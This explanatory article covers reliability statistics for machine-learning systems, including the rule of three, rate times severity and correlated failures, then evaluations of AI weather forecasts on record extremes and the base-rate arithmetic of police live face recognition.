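# Reliability rates of machine-learning predictions and the problem of rare failures

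## What an error rate says and what it leaves out

The error rate of a machine-learning system is the share of its predictions that are wrong on a stated set of cases. Such a system works out its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. If an e-mail spam filter of this kind puts 999 of every 1,000 messages in the right folder, its error rate is 0.1% and its accuracy is 99.9%. That is excellent for most mail, but someone who receives 40 messages a day will still find about 15 in the wrong folder over a year. Most of those will be newsletters, but one might be a job offer with a deadline.

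We need two more quantities, exposure and severity, to estimate a system's harm from its error rate. Exposure is how much people use the system, measured in predictions, searches, miles or tasks. Severity is how much harm one error does. A rare failure here means an error too infrequent to show up in ordinary testing. It becomes a problem when exposure is large enough for it to occur anyway, or when severity is so high that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

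Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) complain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that accounts of AI incidents seldom include a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours of work or calls to a software tool. Without that denominator, a count of failures cannot be converted into a rate. Fifty failures in a month would be an alarming rate (5%) for a system that handled a thousand tasks, but a remarkably low one (one in a million) for a system that handled fifty million.

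An error rate also depends on the set of cases used to measure it. The same spam filter will have different error rates on a mailbox full of spam and on one with little spam. The proportion of messages that are spam is called the base rate. The error rate also drops if the filter can leave doubtful messages unsorted, just as a temperature forecast is wrong less often if it can give a wider range.

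Many systems also attach a confidence level to each prediction. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of software that predicts where a pedestrian is heading. If well-calibrated software assigns 99% confidence to a set of likely destinations, the pedestrian's actual destination must be in that set 99% of the time.

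A model can have good calibration or high accuracy without having both. If 40% of mail is spam, a filter that gives every message a 40% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate spam from other mail. A filter that is right 99.9% of the time but always shows 99.99% confidence makes ten times as many errors as its users have reason to expect.

### Expected failures, and the chance of at least one

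If p is the error rate as a fraction and n is the exposure, meaning the number of predictions made, the expected number of failures is n × p. A person who receives 40 messages a day receives 14,600 a year, so a filter with an error rate of 0.001 would be expected to make 14,600 × 0.001, or 14.6, errors a year. A mail provider that runs the same filter on a billion messages a day should expect a million errors daily.

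With a severe error, the more pressing question is often whether it will happen at all. If each prediction goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then each goes right with probability 1 − p and all n go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per use, a million uses will produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%. The average is still 1 because some runs of a million uses contain two or three failures, which offsets the 37% that contain none. The chance of at least one failure is only 9.5% over 100,000 uses, but it rises to 95% over three million and 99.995% over ten million.

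A customer who will use the product a few thousand times in a lifetime can therefore reasonably dismiss this error. The company that sells the product has to plan for the error as a near certainty, because p is the same for every use but n, the number of uses, is much larger across all customers.

### The rule of three

A tester has the reverse problem. The tests are over, n of them, and nothing went wrong. How large could p still be?

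If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a real stroke of luck, something that happens only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n test cases, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its error rate, because any higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

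| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Failures in a million uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | about 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the tests have not ruled out, not a forecast of the actual rate.

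Much of the thinking here comes from medicine, where a claim of safety often rests on the absence of any bad reaction so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the exact version of the same calculation to software that reads amounts and identifiers off financial documents. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 critical items come out wrong takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error, or roughly 4,700 if there is one error.

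The rule assumes that the tester fixed n in advance and that each run either fails or doesn't. Developers of complicated systems often check results as they go and stop testing when the results seem good enough. They also often worry less about known failures than about kinds nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the probability that the next run will produce a new kind of failure.

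Li and colleagues start from an estimate that Good published in 1953, which can tell a naturalist how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species. Its simplest form divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions produced 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, even if the developer stops testing when the number looks low enough.

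### Rate times severity

Consider two systems. System A is wrong 5% of the time, and each error costs 1 unit, whatever the unit is. System B is wrong 0.1% of the time, and each error costs 1,000 units. The expected harm per use is the error rate times the severity:

- System A: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units
- System B: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit

Anyone choosing between A and B by accuracy would pick B, which makes one-fiftieth as many errors but does 20 times the harm.

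Safety engineers have long multiplied the likelihood of a harm by its severity. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, which lets engineers put a nuclear meltdown and a car crash on one scale. The textbook chapter *Safety* says that risk managers rank hazards by likelihood times severity, and that rough labels such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually good enough for deciding what to fix first. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that civil aviation rules permit a lower probability of failure when the worst credible effect is more severe. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for a minor failure, one that causes passengers some discomfort or gives the crew slightly more work.

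Severity is usually the harder of the two factors to estimate. Pan and colleagues describe the failures of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) as heavy-tailed in severity, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. For example, if 999 in 1,000 errors each do 1 unit of harm and the remaining one does a million, the average error does about 1,001 units. A tester who collects 100 errors and measures the harm of each accurately has a 90% chance of finding only 1-unit errors, and would then underestimate the average harm by a factor of about a thousand.

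Reducing how often a system fails can make its failures more severe. *Safety* cites the engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does, the pressure inside may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas in time does more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls. In software, an undo button or a separate check that blocks dangerous actions serves the same purpose without changing the model's error rate.

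### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas for n × p, for at least one failure and for 3/n are valid only if the test cases resemble real use. The last two also require errors to occur independently of one another. Anyone who applies one overall rate to every user also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the cases.

When engineers combine unreliable parts, the reliability of the whole depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. Pai describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft comes near a no-entry sign. The neural network that looks for the sign may miss it in 10% of single camera images, which would be far too often if the system relied on one image. But the system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if it finds it in at least 6. If the misses are independent, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 is about 5 in 100,000, well within the target of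 20 in 100,000 per taxi operation.

Fog or a dirty lens could spoil all 12 images together. In the extreme case, where either every image shows the sign clearly or none does, the warning fails 10% of the time. That is about 2,000 times the earlier figure, with the same error rate per image. Pai states the independence assumption openly, and the result depends heavily on it. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

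Field records show this bunching. Pan and colleagues reanalysed California's disengagement figures from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is a self-driving test car leaving autonomous mode, not a crash. The monthly counts for Waymo, one of the companies testing there, varied about twice as much as independent events would. If the events were treated as independent, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly. Once the researchers widened the margin of error to match the real variation, they could no longer distinguish that trend from no change.

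Test runs also aren't independent when they repeat the same input. A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same response to an identical input every time, as Pai notes, so a thousand runs on one photograph amount to one test.

An error rate measured in tests may not hold in real use. Learning algorithms are designed to keep the average error low, and according to the National Academies, they tend to do so by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. This becomes a problem when the mix of cases changes, for instance when a university hospital's imaging software is used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

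Suppose 1% of patients at the first hospital have an unusual condition, and the software is wrong on 20% of them and on 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.7%. At the second hospital, 10% of patients have the condition, and the overall rate is about 2.5%, even though the software is the same. The average is misleading at the first hospital too, because patients there with the condition face an error rate of 20%. Errors clustered in this way can fall almost entirely on one group while the overall rate stays low.

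More testing does not fully solve this problem. Engineers can test a system on objects it has never seen, but the National Academies point out that engineers cannot check before deployment whether those objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones it will encounter later. For a real product, then, the uncertainty after n tests without a failure is larger than 3/n, often by an unknown amount.

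### How low is low enough

Machine-learning research and safety engineering have set very different standards for acceptable error rates. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a webinar in which George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who chaired the National Academies committee, said that in machine learning "people may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent". In a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure people or destroy property, he said engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

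The committee's example is ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph. The National Academies quote a best score of 97.0%, from a 2019 paper. That is three errors in 100, which is 30 million times the rate of one in a billion, and the committee does not believe that existing machine-learning methods can close the gap by themselves. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another committee member, attributed the gap to what each field measures. Frueh reports him as saying that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case, especially where a mistake could mean hitting a pedestrian.

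The factor of 30 million does overstate the gap. ImageNet's error rate is per photograph and counts every mistake, including mistaking one breed of dog for another. Aviation's targets are per flight or per flight hour and depend on severity, and a figure as strict as 10⁻⁹ applies only to critical subsystems. Pai's sign detector also shows how a component that is wrong one time in ten can be part of a system that meets its target, if the errors are independent enough. The committee similarly recommends backing up the cameras with radar and laser sensors, and using components that report high uncertainty so that the car can slow down and look again. Even so, a large gap remains for the most serious failures.

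Ordinary testing could not show that anyone had closed the gap, either. By the rule of three, establishing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ takes three billion trials without a failure, which at one an hour is more than 340,000 years. Pai explains that aviation guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require a more rigorous development process the worse the possible effects are. It isn't obvious how to apply that approach to a model whose behaviour comes from its training examples.

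Others would judge a machine by whether it does better than whoever, or whatever, does the job now, rather than by its absolute error rate. *Safety* applies this standard to a delivery robot that drives on the sidewalk: people may accept it as safe enough if its accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause. The argument has force, because if people cause 50 injuries a year in some line of work and a machine would cause 10, each year spent waiting for a machine that causes none means 40 injuries that could have been avoided. The National Academies partly agree. They treat tolerable risk as a social judgement that varies with the setting, note that the Wright brothers accepted more danger than anyone would today, and warn that too strict a limit can hold back innovation.

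In some fields this standard is still strict. Road traffic in the United States kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile (a guess, but only the order of magnitude matters), that is one fatal decision in ten billion, which is stricter than 10⁻⁹. Commercial jets also set a very high standard. At the 2022 fatality risk that the National Academies cite, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The two standards differ most where the existing system is poor. If clerks mistype 3% of invoices, a program that gets 1% wrong may be a clear improvement, even though that error rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

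However, the comparison has to include exposure and severity. A machine that errs half as often as a person but is used ten times as much because it is cheap will make five times as many errors. If its errors are also of a kind that people rarely make, each may do more or less harm than a human error, and comparing only the error rates repeats the mistake of choosing system B for its accuracy. If expected harm is compared instead, the older system is probably the better standard for deciding whether to deploy at all. An absolute target is more useful to an engineer deciding how much error each component may contribute.

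Anyone who prefers to judge a machine against human performance still has to show that it does at least as well. Under the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car is no deadlier than the average car on American roads takes about 300 million miles without a death.

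## Weather forecasts by machine learning and record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting provides many more trials than most other uses of machine learning. A global model forecasts the weather for every cell of a grid covering the Earth, and anyone can compare the forecast with the actual weather a few days later. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, scored models on 244,450 land cells twice a day throughout 2020. That makes about 179 million cases for each lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes.

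Averaged over collections of this size, machine-learning models now match or beat the best physics-based ones. Researchers disagree about how the two compare in the roughly one case in a thousand where the weather breaks a local record. These cases barely affect the average, but they can do great harm because people prepare for the weather of recent decades.

### How the models forecast

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere and solves equations for how it will move and change. Researchers usually compare new models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES has a grid spacing of about 9 km.

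The machine-learning models in these comparisons contain no such equations. Their developers train them on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to cover the whole globe. A model learns from decades of this data how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, advances six hours at a time and uses each result as input for the next step. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, chains together networks that step forward 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours. FuXi, from Fudan University, uses three networks in turn, tuned for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15.

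A machine-learning model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026). Weather centres already use machine-learning models operationally (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, 2026). ECMWF has run its own, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since 2025.

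All of these forecasts get worse with lead time. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small uncertainties about its present state grow into a wide range of possible futures. Forecasters estimate that range with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model. If 10 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble predict frost, the forecast chance of frost is 20%. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time.

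### Why squared error mutes extremes

Developers often train a deterministic model to make its average squared error as small as possible. If x is the forecast and Y the temperature that will occur, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of Y + (mean of Y − x)²

The forecast cannot change the variance, so the best choice of x is the conditional mean, which is the mean of all the futures still possible given what is known today. Training on absolute error would instead favour the median, as Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*.

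Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The record is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so tomorrow has about a 7% chance of breaking it. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 38 °C, which is below the record. Over 1,000 such days, about 67 would break the record, and the forecast would predict none of them.

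If opening cooling centres costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 units on a record-hot day, opening them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a record is above 5%. A city that had only the figure of 38 °C would probably not open them, though it would if it had the full bell curve.

HRES also produces a single forecast, but that forecast is one simulated future rather than an average over many. A number drawn at random from the bell curve each day would be above 41 °C on about 67 of the 1,000 days, though usually not on the days that were actually that hot. Its expected squared error would be 8, twice that of always forecasting 38 °C. A model can therefore have the lower average error and still never forecast a record.

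Averaging has a stronger effect at longer lead times, when the possible outcomes differ more. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each model forecast a record on the same 4.6 million cases from 2020. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES's count rose from 4,438 to 4,681. Pangu-Weather's count also rose slightly, so not every machine-learning model shows this decline.

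### The 2026 test on record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues defined a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month, as the highest or lowest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. A mild January day can therefore be a heat record. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi using the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

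Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three machine-learning models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond day five. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

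The machine-learning models forecast too few records and often missed the same ones. Consulting a second such model therefore protects a forecaster less than if the two models were independent, much as fog could spoil all 12 camera images in Pai's aircraft system. The models also forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

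Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They argued that physical equations still hold in conditions nobody has recorded, whereas a model trained on past weather mostly interpolates between examples. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, presented the result as applying to AI models in general, although the study tested only deterministic ones.

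### The error of selecting cases by outcome

A forecast of the mean looks too low if the evaluator keeps only the days that turned out hot. The table below uses the earlier forecast of 38 °C, which is ideal by construction.

| Days kept | Average temperature on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 41.9 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
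| Above 43 °C | 43.6 °C | 5.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, even though there is no cap and no failure to extrapolate. The mean of 38 °C includes the cooler days that could have happened, which the evaluator has excluded. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed state of knowledge, a perfect mean forecast underpredicts outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

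Selecting cases by outcome also rewards exaggeration. A forecast of 41.9 °C every day would have very small errors on the record days but would be about 4 °C too hot on average. Lerch and co-authors named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and observed that, because the media concentrate on extreme events, even skilful forecasts are bound to look like failures to the public. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), keeping all the cases but grouping them by outcome does not remove the bias.

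Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and warned against relying only on errors measured on record events. In a further check, they selected cases by forecast, keeping those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use predicted a record. HRES still had smaller errors, though this check used far fewer cases. They also examined how many records each model predicted and how many of its record forecasts came true, and HRES did better on the two measures combined.

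Selection explains the growing shortfall of the machine-learning models better than it explains why HRES had smaller errors. In the example, a random draw from the bell curve has a root mean square error of about 4.4 °C on record days, compared with 4.0 °C for the constant forecast of 38 °C. Selection alone therefore would not give a simulated future smaller errors. HRES might have had them because it forecasts extremes too often, contains information that the other models lack, or resembles the data that the evaluators treat as the truth.

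### Scores that count every case

To avoid the dilemma, an evaluator can score every case, including the days on which nothing unusual happened, with what statisticians call a proper score. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probabilities that he or she really believes. The Brier score does this for a yes-or-no event such as a broken record:

Brier score = (p − o)²

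Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The evaluator averages the score over all cases, and lower is better. If the true chance of a record is 7%, a forecaster who always says 7% can expect a score of 0.065, one who always says 0% can expect 0.070, and one who always says 100% can expect 0.93. On the record days alone, the forecaster who always says 100% would get a perfect score of 0, and the one who always says 7% would get 0.86.

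The Brier score ignores how hot it gets above the threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and amounts to adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. To concentrate on extremes, evaluators use a threshold-weighted version that adds up only the thresholds from t upwards:

twCRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, from z = t to infinity

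F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual temperature y was z or lower, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, summed over all temperatures z above the record.

In the example, with t set at the record of 41 °C, the score is about 1.9 °C if the day reaches 43 °C and about 0.002 °C if it stays below the record. The second penalty is tiny because the forecast gave a record only a small chance. Exaggerating that chance would increase the penalty on the 93% of days without a record. Exaggeration brings no advantage on average because the evaluator sets t from past weather before the outcome is known.

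### Ensembles of machine-learning forecasts

Two preprints of October 2026 applied such scores to machine-learning ensembles. These ensembles can give a record a 7% chance, for example, even when their average forecast stays below the record. Wessel and colleagues compared two machine-learning ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, using forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 up to five days ahead.

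Of the heat records that occurred, 39–45% exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based members even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the machine-learning ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one that occurred.

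These percentages again come only from cases in which a record occurred, so an ensemble that forecasts too much heat would do well on them. In Wessel and colleagues' results, for example, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16% of records after a routine statistical correction, but began forecasting them too often.

The Brier score over all cases is better evidence. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, WeatherGen 21% better, and the corrected physics-based ensemble 14% better. The advantage of the machine-learning ensembles shrank as lead time increased, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated for records overall. They occurred about 0.97 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

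Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four machine-learning ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They set the scoring threshold at the old record, then moved it further out in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. Two days ahead, the threshold-weighted score for heat was 18–34% better than that of the physics-based ensemble at the record, and 55–62% better two standard deviations beyond it. If machine-learning models were generally unable to forecast beyond past records, this advantage should have shrunk.

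However, only 28 cases of heat passed that furthest threshold, and neighbouring cells may have recorded the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble gave such extreme heat about eight times the probability that its actual frequency justified, so most of the machine-learning ensembles' improvement at this threshold came from raising fewer false alarms in cases that did not pass it. When the researchers scored the whole forecast distribution on the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 was about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Selecting cases by outcome makes that figure less reliable, but it is still a reason not to read the 55–62% improvement as better warning of the worst heat.

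In the 203 cases of extreme cold beyond the corresponding threshold, WeatherNext 2's forecasts two days ahead had a threshold-weighted error of 0.38 °C, about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

Results for wind were less consistent. ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time tested. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were 16% better than the physics-based ensemble at the record boundary two days ahead, but nearly 5% worse for the most extreme winds ten days ahead. GenCast-mini, a small version of a Google model, was worse throughout.

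### What counts as the actual weather

Researchers score these forecasts against either ERA5 or the starting state of HRES, ECMWF's estimate of the weather at that moment. Neither is a perfect map of past temperatures. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF estimate, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice: they scored the machine-learning models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined deterministic forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored all the models against the same data. The table gives the root mean square error of two-day forecasts for the heat records in ERA5.

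| Data treated as the truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| ECMWF estimate | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

The forecasts and selected cases are the same in both rows, yet HRES goes from worst to best. Each model does best, or close to it, when scored against the kind of data it starts from. Zhang and colleagues also scored every model against the ECMWF estimate, and HRES did best there too, but that estimate favours HRES.

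The result for wind has held up better than the rest of the original finding. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever data set the researchers used to pick the records or to measure the errors. The result still depends on selecting cases by outcome.

The choice of data affects the ensemble studies as well. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the ECMWF estimate, but the advantage of the machine-learning ensembles was inconsistent when they used ERA5, so they also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There, 62–63% of station records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, while 50–52% were hotter than every member of the machine-learning ensembles. The machine-learning ensembles still did better, but by a much smaller margin than against the ECMWF estimate.

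Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 as their main reference, and they acknowledge that a mismatch between ERA5 and ECMWF's newer model may explain part of the growing advantage for heat. When they used the ECMWF estimate instead, three of the four ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based one at the record boundary, but in most comparisons these three still did better than it for more extreme heat.

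### Misses and false alarms

Two papers on evaluation methods examine why deterministic models rank so differently from one study to the next. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) measures how much information about extremes a forecast contains, even if its values are not extreme enough. It uses past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to convert each single-value forecast into a probability distribution, requiring that a higher forecast never imply a lower distribution, and then scores the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

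A forecast of 38 °C can be useful in this sense if forecasts of 38 °C have often preceded records and forecasts of 35 °C have not. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time tested in 2020. The method measures only potential skill, because the researchers fitted the correction on the same data they used for scoring. A weather service would have to fit the correction on earlier years, which would contain few records to fit it on.

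The October paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, carries particular weight because Zhang, who led the original study, co-wrote it. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on records in 2022, using the ECMWF estimate as the truth for all four. HRES again generally scored best when the researchers kept only observed records. It no longer consistently scored best on the measure of potential skill, and at longer lead times it ranked last on a squared error that is weighted towards extremes and also counts false alarms.

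The table shows the share of record-breaking events that each model missed and the share of its record forecasts that were false alarms. The figures combine lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
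| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES correctly forecast more heat and wind records than Aurora did. For heat, this was partly because it forecast 1.5 times as many records as occurred, though it forecast about the right number of wind records. Aurora rarely forecast records, but when it did, the forecasts were much more likely to be correct.

Ranking these by any score requires a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does. The weighted squared error that put HRES last penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when forecast and outcome lie equally far from the threshold. A city that fears an unannounced heatwave far more than an unnecessary warning would want a score that penalises misses more heavily. For such a city, the high miss rates that Zhang and colleagues found are dangerous, whatever their cause, if officials use a deterministic machine-learning forecast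 without adjusting it. But the later work undermines the conclusion, drawn from those misses, that machine-learning models are generally unable to forecast unprecedented weather.

The evidence for machine-learning ensembles is still limited. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues both use data from 2022, overlapping sets of models and the same physics-based ensemble, so their agreement on heat is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. ECMWF has also since increased the resolution of that ensemble. Neither study covers tropical cyclones or extreme rain, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether machine-learning models can forecast these beyond the historical record. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models.

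## Police face recognition and the search for rare faces

People on a police watchlist are very rare in an ordinary crowd. To find them, police forces use software that compares photographs. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers, and its developers train it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The software then calculates a similarity score for any two faces and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen.

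Passport gates use face recognition software to compare a photograph of the traveller with the one in the passport. To identify an unknown suspect, detectives submit a picture, and the software ranks the most similar faces in a stored gallery of thousands or millions of mugshots or driver's licences. In live face recognition, cameras scan a crowd and alert officers to any face that resembles one on a watchlist. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that officers with a watchlist already know whom they are looking for, whereas a gallery search may produce the first named suspect in an investigation.

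### Base rates and the share of alerts that are right

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted faces and gives a false alert for 0.1% of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only 9 of about 109 alerts are right, or 8%, even though the software handled 99.9% of the faces correctly. Only 0.1% of innocent passers-by set off an alert, but they account for 92% of alerts. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the 92% figure, because the 99.9% alone may suggest that the alert is almost certainly right.

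Let b be the base rate of wanted people in the crowd, d the share of them that the software detects, and f the false-alert rate among everyone else. Then:

share of alerts that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, half the alerts are right once f falls to about d × b. In the example, that means a false-alert rate of 0.009%. The table shows how the share of correct alerts changes with the crowd and the software.

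| Wanted people among 100,000 | False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

An early deployment in London had results close to those in the first row. According to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*, cameras at Oxford Circus in 2020 produced eight alerts, and only one was for a person the police wanted. The seven false alerts were 0.08% of the 8,600 faces scanned.

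### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) has since improved on that result. South West Londoner reports that the share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The Met's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, and the force also publishes a count for each deployment. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October, with watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 people. The 2026 totals below are sums of the rows in that list, and they are approximate because a few rows contain inconsistent figures.

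For comparison, Eurasia Review reports figures from a smaller trial in Western Australia, and Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports figures from another smaller trial by the British Transport Police, which scanned passengers at London railway stations from February to July.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | False share of alerts |
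|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 814 | 87.5% |
| Met, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 3 | 0.5% |
| Met, Jan–Oct 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | about 4 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | about 9 | 3.8% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | about 2 | 100% |

The railway trial had the fewest false alerts per face, but its only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate what share of alerts would be wrong, but the result shows what can happen when hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past, or when the software misses those who do. The trial cost more than £320,000, and no arrests resulted directly from its alerts.

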